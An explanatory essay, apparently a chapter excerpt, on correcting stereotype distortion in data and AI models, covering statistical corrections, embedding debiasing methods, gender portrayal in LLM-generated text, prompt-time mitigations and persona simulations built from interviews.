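For the commuters, an ε of 0.2 gives a ρ of 3.7, and the corrected share of cyclists is 16%. An ε of 0.69, just large enough to allow for the true difference in cycling, gives a ρ of 0.72 and a share of 31%. As with the exemplar, the correction depends heavily on how much real difference ε allows.

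### Tests on artificial data

Abbasi and colleagues tried both corrections on the simulated data from their classification, regression and clustering experiments. In the hiring example, the correction greatly reduced the number of extra Asian applicants the naive Bayes classifier selected. It failed when the stereotype was so strong that almost every Asian applicant had a good math record, because the data then contained almost no information about Asian applicants without one. In the regression experiment, the correction narrowed the gap in predicted outcomes between the groups.

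The clustering results were the clearest. Clusters in the corrected data matched the original ones even after a strong pull, and the groups were evenly mixed again. Requiring each cluster to contain a mix of groups no longer raised the clustering error, which supports the idea that the distortion caused the apparent trade-off between fairness and clustering accuracy.

These tests were favorable to the corrections because Abbasi and colleagues distorted the data with the same formulas that the corrections reverse. In the regression and clustering experiments, they also drew both groups from the same distribution, so the equal-groups assumption was true. It was false in the hiring experiment, where they made the Asian applicants better at math before adding any stereotype.

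The hiring result also doesn't show which version of the procedure produced it, because both versions would reduce the distortion when there are only two traits. If a stereotype of ρ = 2 has raised the share of Asian applicants with a good math record from 60% to 88%, the printed version would lower it to 77% and the correct version would lower it to 60%.

### When groups really differ

Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-groups assumption can be false, since women, for example, are shorter than men on average. They adopt the assumption because much discrimination research implicitly relies on it.

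The correction can erase a real difference between the groups. In the example of the four applicants, suppose the employer estimates α correctly from the spread but assumes that both groups originally had the same centroid. The shared point would then have to be (100, 40), where there is no applicant. Reversing a pull toward that point gives the applicants scores of (50, 80), (60, 50), (70, 70) and (80, 40), which are the comparison group's scores. Each applicant loses 10 points that they earned on the test.

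Friedler and colleagues describe the same problem in decisions. If one group really is better at a task but a system gives both groups the same outcomes, members of the better group get worse decisions than less skilled members of the other. Friedler and colleagues regard this as discrimination against the better group.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, calculated the cost in accuracy. When a system has to give positive decisions to two groups at the same rate, its accuracy, averaged over the groups, can be at most

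1 − ½ × (true difference between the groups)

If 60% of one group and 40% of another equally large group are qualified, a system that accepts both groups at the same rate can be at most 90% accurate. It can reach 90% by judging everyone in the first group correctly and wrongly accepting 20% of the second. If the same share of each group is qualified, the system can be 100% accurate.

The dispute is also partly moral, since some people would ignore even real differences that group members couldn't control. Friedler and colleagues cite John Roemer's view that people disagree about the age until which society should equalize opportunities, and after which individuals should answer for their own choices and effort. A college could therefore use corrected scores as a policy while accepting that they misdescribe its applicants today. But those scores would be a poor guide to which students need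 extra teaching in the first term.

Yeom and Tschantz propose assuming that some fraction of the recorded gap is real. If the records show a gap of 20 percentage points and a quarter of it is real, a system's decisions may differ between groups by up to 5 points. This is more realistic than assuming that all or none of the gap is real, but the fraction has to come from evidence outside the records. They decline to offer an algorithm that removes the gap, because they consider this treating the symptom, and instead recommend investigating whether the cause is the learning method, the features or the records. The law can also limit corrections. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap.

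Ordinary people also seem to care whether a difference is real. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants who learned that the groups performed differently tended to prefer options that preserved the difference over options that made the groups equal. The study suggests the reason for a gap matters, since biased sampling may justify a correction that a real difference would not. The findings are evidence about which corrections people will accept, but they can't show whether a particular gap is real.

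A correction can also widen the gap it should close if it rests on a wrong assumption. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested several corrections on the predictions of an early warning system for students. One of them, applied to domestic and international students, changed 706 of 42,138 predictions, all for international students. This smaller group already received positive predictions more often than domestic students (92% compared with 76%), and the correction raised its rate to 96%. Its false positive rate rose from 56% to 77%. The method apparently relies on the assumption that the smaller group receives too few positive predictions.

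### Removing a group direction from embeddings

The coordinates of an embedding seldom have names, so nobody can pick out the stereotyped features and correct only those. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, looked for a direction instead. They took pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one embedding from the other, and found that the differences pointed in much the same direction. They then removed this gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as the names of occupations:

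w′ = w − (w · g)g

Here w is a word's embedding, g is the gender direction with a length of 1, and w · g is how far w extends along g. The method also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias survives the correction. They took the 500 words that leaned most toward men in the original embeddings and the 500 that leaned most toward women, then clustered their corrected embeddings into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other stereotypically female occupations.

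Later methods remove more of the information about group membership. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until new classifiers fail. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) needs only one calculation, which makes the smallest change to the embeddings that gives every group the same average. A standard linear classifier, fitted to minimize its average loss, can then do no better than assigning everyone the same probability of belonging to any given group.

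A modern language model calculates a word's embedding from the sentence around it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found a gender direction in four such models and measured where first names fell along it. The same name moved toward the female side in sentences about stereotypically female jobs and toward the male side in sentences about stereotypically male ones. Names used by both women and men moved the most. A developer would therefore have to remove the direction from the embeddings calculated for each new sentence, because there is no single embedding per word to correct.

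None of these methods restores differences within a group that a stereotype has removed. In the employer example, after the pull toward (90, 40), removing the direction that joins the two groups' centroids leaves a single number for each person. Both groups average about 84 on it, so a standard linear classifier could not tell them apart. But all four applicants are within 6 points of this average, and everyone in the comparison group is nearly 10 points or more away from it. A rule based on distance from the average would assign all eight people to the correct group.

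The applicants' standard deviation is also still half the comparison group's, and some differences between applicants have shrunk further. The applicants whose true scores were (60, 80) and (80, 70) were originally 22 points apart. The pull reduced this distance to 11, and removing the direction reduced it to less than 1.

Erasing group membership from embeddings can prevent a later correction, just as deleting the column for race or sex can. It also removes accurate associations along with exaggerated ones, which Chien and Danks warn can be harmful.

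### More women, similar portrayals

Developers can also try to make a model's training data or output more varied. The easiest thing to change is how often a group appears, but that doesn't necessarily change how the model portrays the group's members.

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and character descriptions for 63 occupations from prompts that didn't specify a gender. On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, including in most occupations that men dominate. The share of women hardly changed in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. In occupations that women dominate, the models exaggerated women's majority. GPT-3.5 and Llama never wrote about a non-binary person, and GPT-4o mini did so in fewer than half of the occupations.

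*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar pattern in stories that ten models generated about 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in 5. For every model, fewer than 20% of the characters in the median occupation were men, compared with 47% in US labor statistics.

To study the portrayals, Mickel and colleagues looked for words that the models used significantly more often for one gender within the same occupation. They compared these with the words the models used when the prompt specified a woman or a man. The models portrayed women similarly whether or not the prompt specified gender, and the same was true of men. Words about care, empathy and appearance were mostly associated with women, and the associations between sports words and gender followed stereotypes. Contrary to stereotype, words about family were more strongly associated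 with men.

The resemblance was stronger on average in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5, a change Mickel and colleagues report as statistically significant. So the newer model wrote about women more often and described them in more gendered terms. If 30% of a model's biographies of women call them nurturing, raising women's share of all biographies from 40% to 70% raises the number that call a woman nurturing from 12 to 21 in every 100.

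Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately increased the number of women but had no access to the training process, so their study did not experimentally test the effects of more varied data. It also measures how portrayals of women differ from portrayals of men, not how much portrayals of women vary. In the geometric model, adding more women adds points to the group but doesn't spread them out if the new points come from the same stereotyped cluster.

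Changing who appears without regard to context can also cause new errors. Mickel and colleagues cite a version of Google's Gemini that drew America's Founding Fathers as Black, Asian or Indigenous, for which Google apologized. They think an attempt to increase representation may have caused this.

### Changes at the time of use

People who can't retrain a model can still change its settings or its prompt. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, it became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. Lee and Jeon report that in an earlier study by Lee, a model portrayed some groups as more uniform than others even when the temperature was varied. A higher temperature adds variety for every group at once, so there is no particular reason to expect it to close a gap between groups. It also varies the wording without adding information about how a group's members differ.

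Telling a model to ignore a person's group works poorly too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three such instructions on a GPT model and a Qwen model, both of which favored Black people in decisions such as awarding a scholarship. The instructions reduced this bias, but none eliminated it in either model. Two of them slightly increased Qwen's preference for women. Both models also became more favorable to everyone than they were when the prompt didn't mention race or gender, and in some cases a preference for a group turned into a bias against it. Leaving the person's group out of the prompt is more reliable, but it can't correct a record that a stereotype has already distorted.

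Wang and colleagues tried replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. They reasoned that web text often includes its author's name but seldom states the author's race. They used two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. On questions about daily life and politics, the names usually made the models' answers for Black men and women more like those of real group members and less like those of outsiders imitating them. The improvement was partial, there were exceptions such as Black men in Llama 2, and names helped less for White people. This method can't help groups that names don't reveal, such as people with impaired vision.

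Some users mention identities in prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues compared identity prompts with prompts based on astrological signs, personality types, short invented biographies and other alternatives. For every model, at least one type of prompt without a protected trait produced answers at least as varied as those from any prompt with one. The invented biographies usually produced the most varied answers, partly because the models repeated details from them. Using these alternatives avoids stereotyping a group, but the answers don't represent any real population.

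A more promising approach is to give the model evidence about the individual. When Zhong and colleagues replaced profiles with conversations, the average homogenization rate fell from 66% to 44%, although the models didn't always get closer to the person. The ratio of group distances fell below 1 in five of the seven models, so those five went from exaggerating the differences between groups to understating them.

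The length of conversation needed also varied among the three models tested. DeepSeek-V3 moved away from the group's centroid from the first turn, GPT-5.1 did so only after all five turns, and Qwen2.5 72B did not do so within five turns.

More information can make homogenization worse. When Zhong and colleagues added a "memory" of values drawn from the survey to the profile they gave GPT-5.1, its homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%. These values were correlated with the demographic traits in the profile, so the model may have treated them as further evidence of the person's group. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that an assistant that stores summaries of its users could stereotype them more than one that stores what they said.

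Long interviews provide much richer evidence about people than demographic descriptions do. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a study that built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and surveys. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later, and accuracy differed less between groups than it did for simulations built from demographic descriptions. But another set of simulated people, also built from detailed data, varied less than the real people did. On new material, their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's answers and drifted toward the population average.

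Dahiya's own system, Anacreon, uses about 400 versions of one model, each trained on text from a different cluster of similar people. On survey questions for small merchants, the median version scored 0.775 on a measure that ranges from 0 for the worst possible answers to 1 for perfect ones. As Dahiya notes, a model can score well on this measure while losing the variety in a population. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, always choosing the middle answer scores 0.70. Dividing people into smaller clusters should reduce the error from treating each person as typical, but each version could still represent its members as closer to the center of their cluster than they are.
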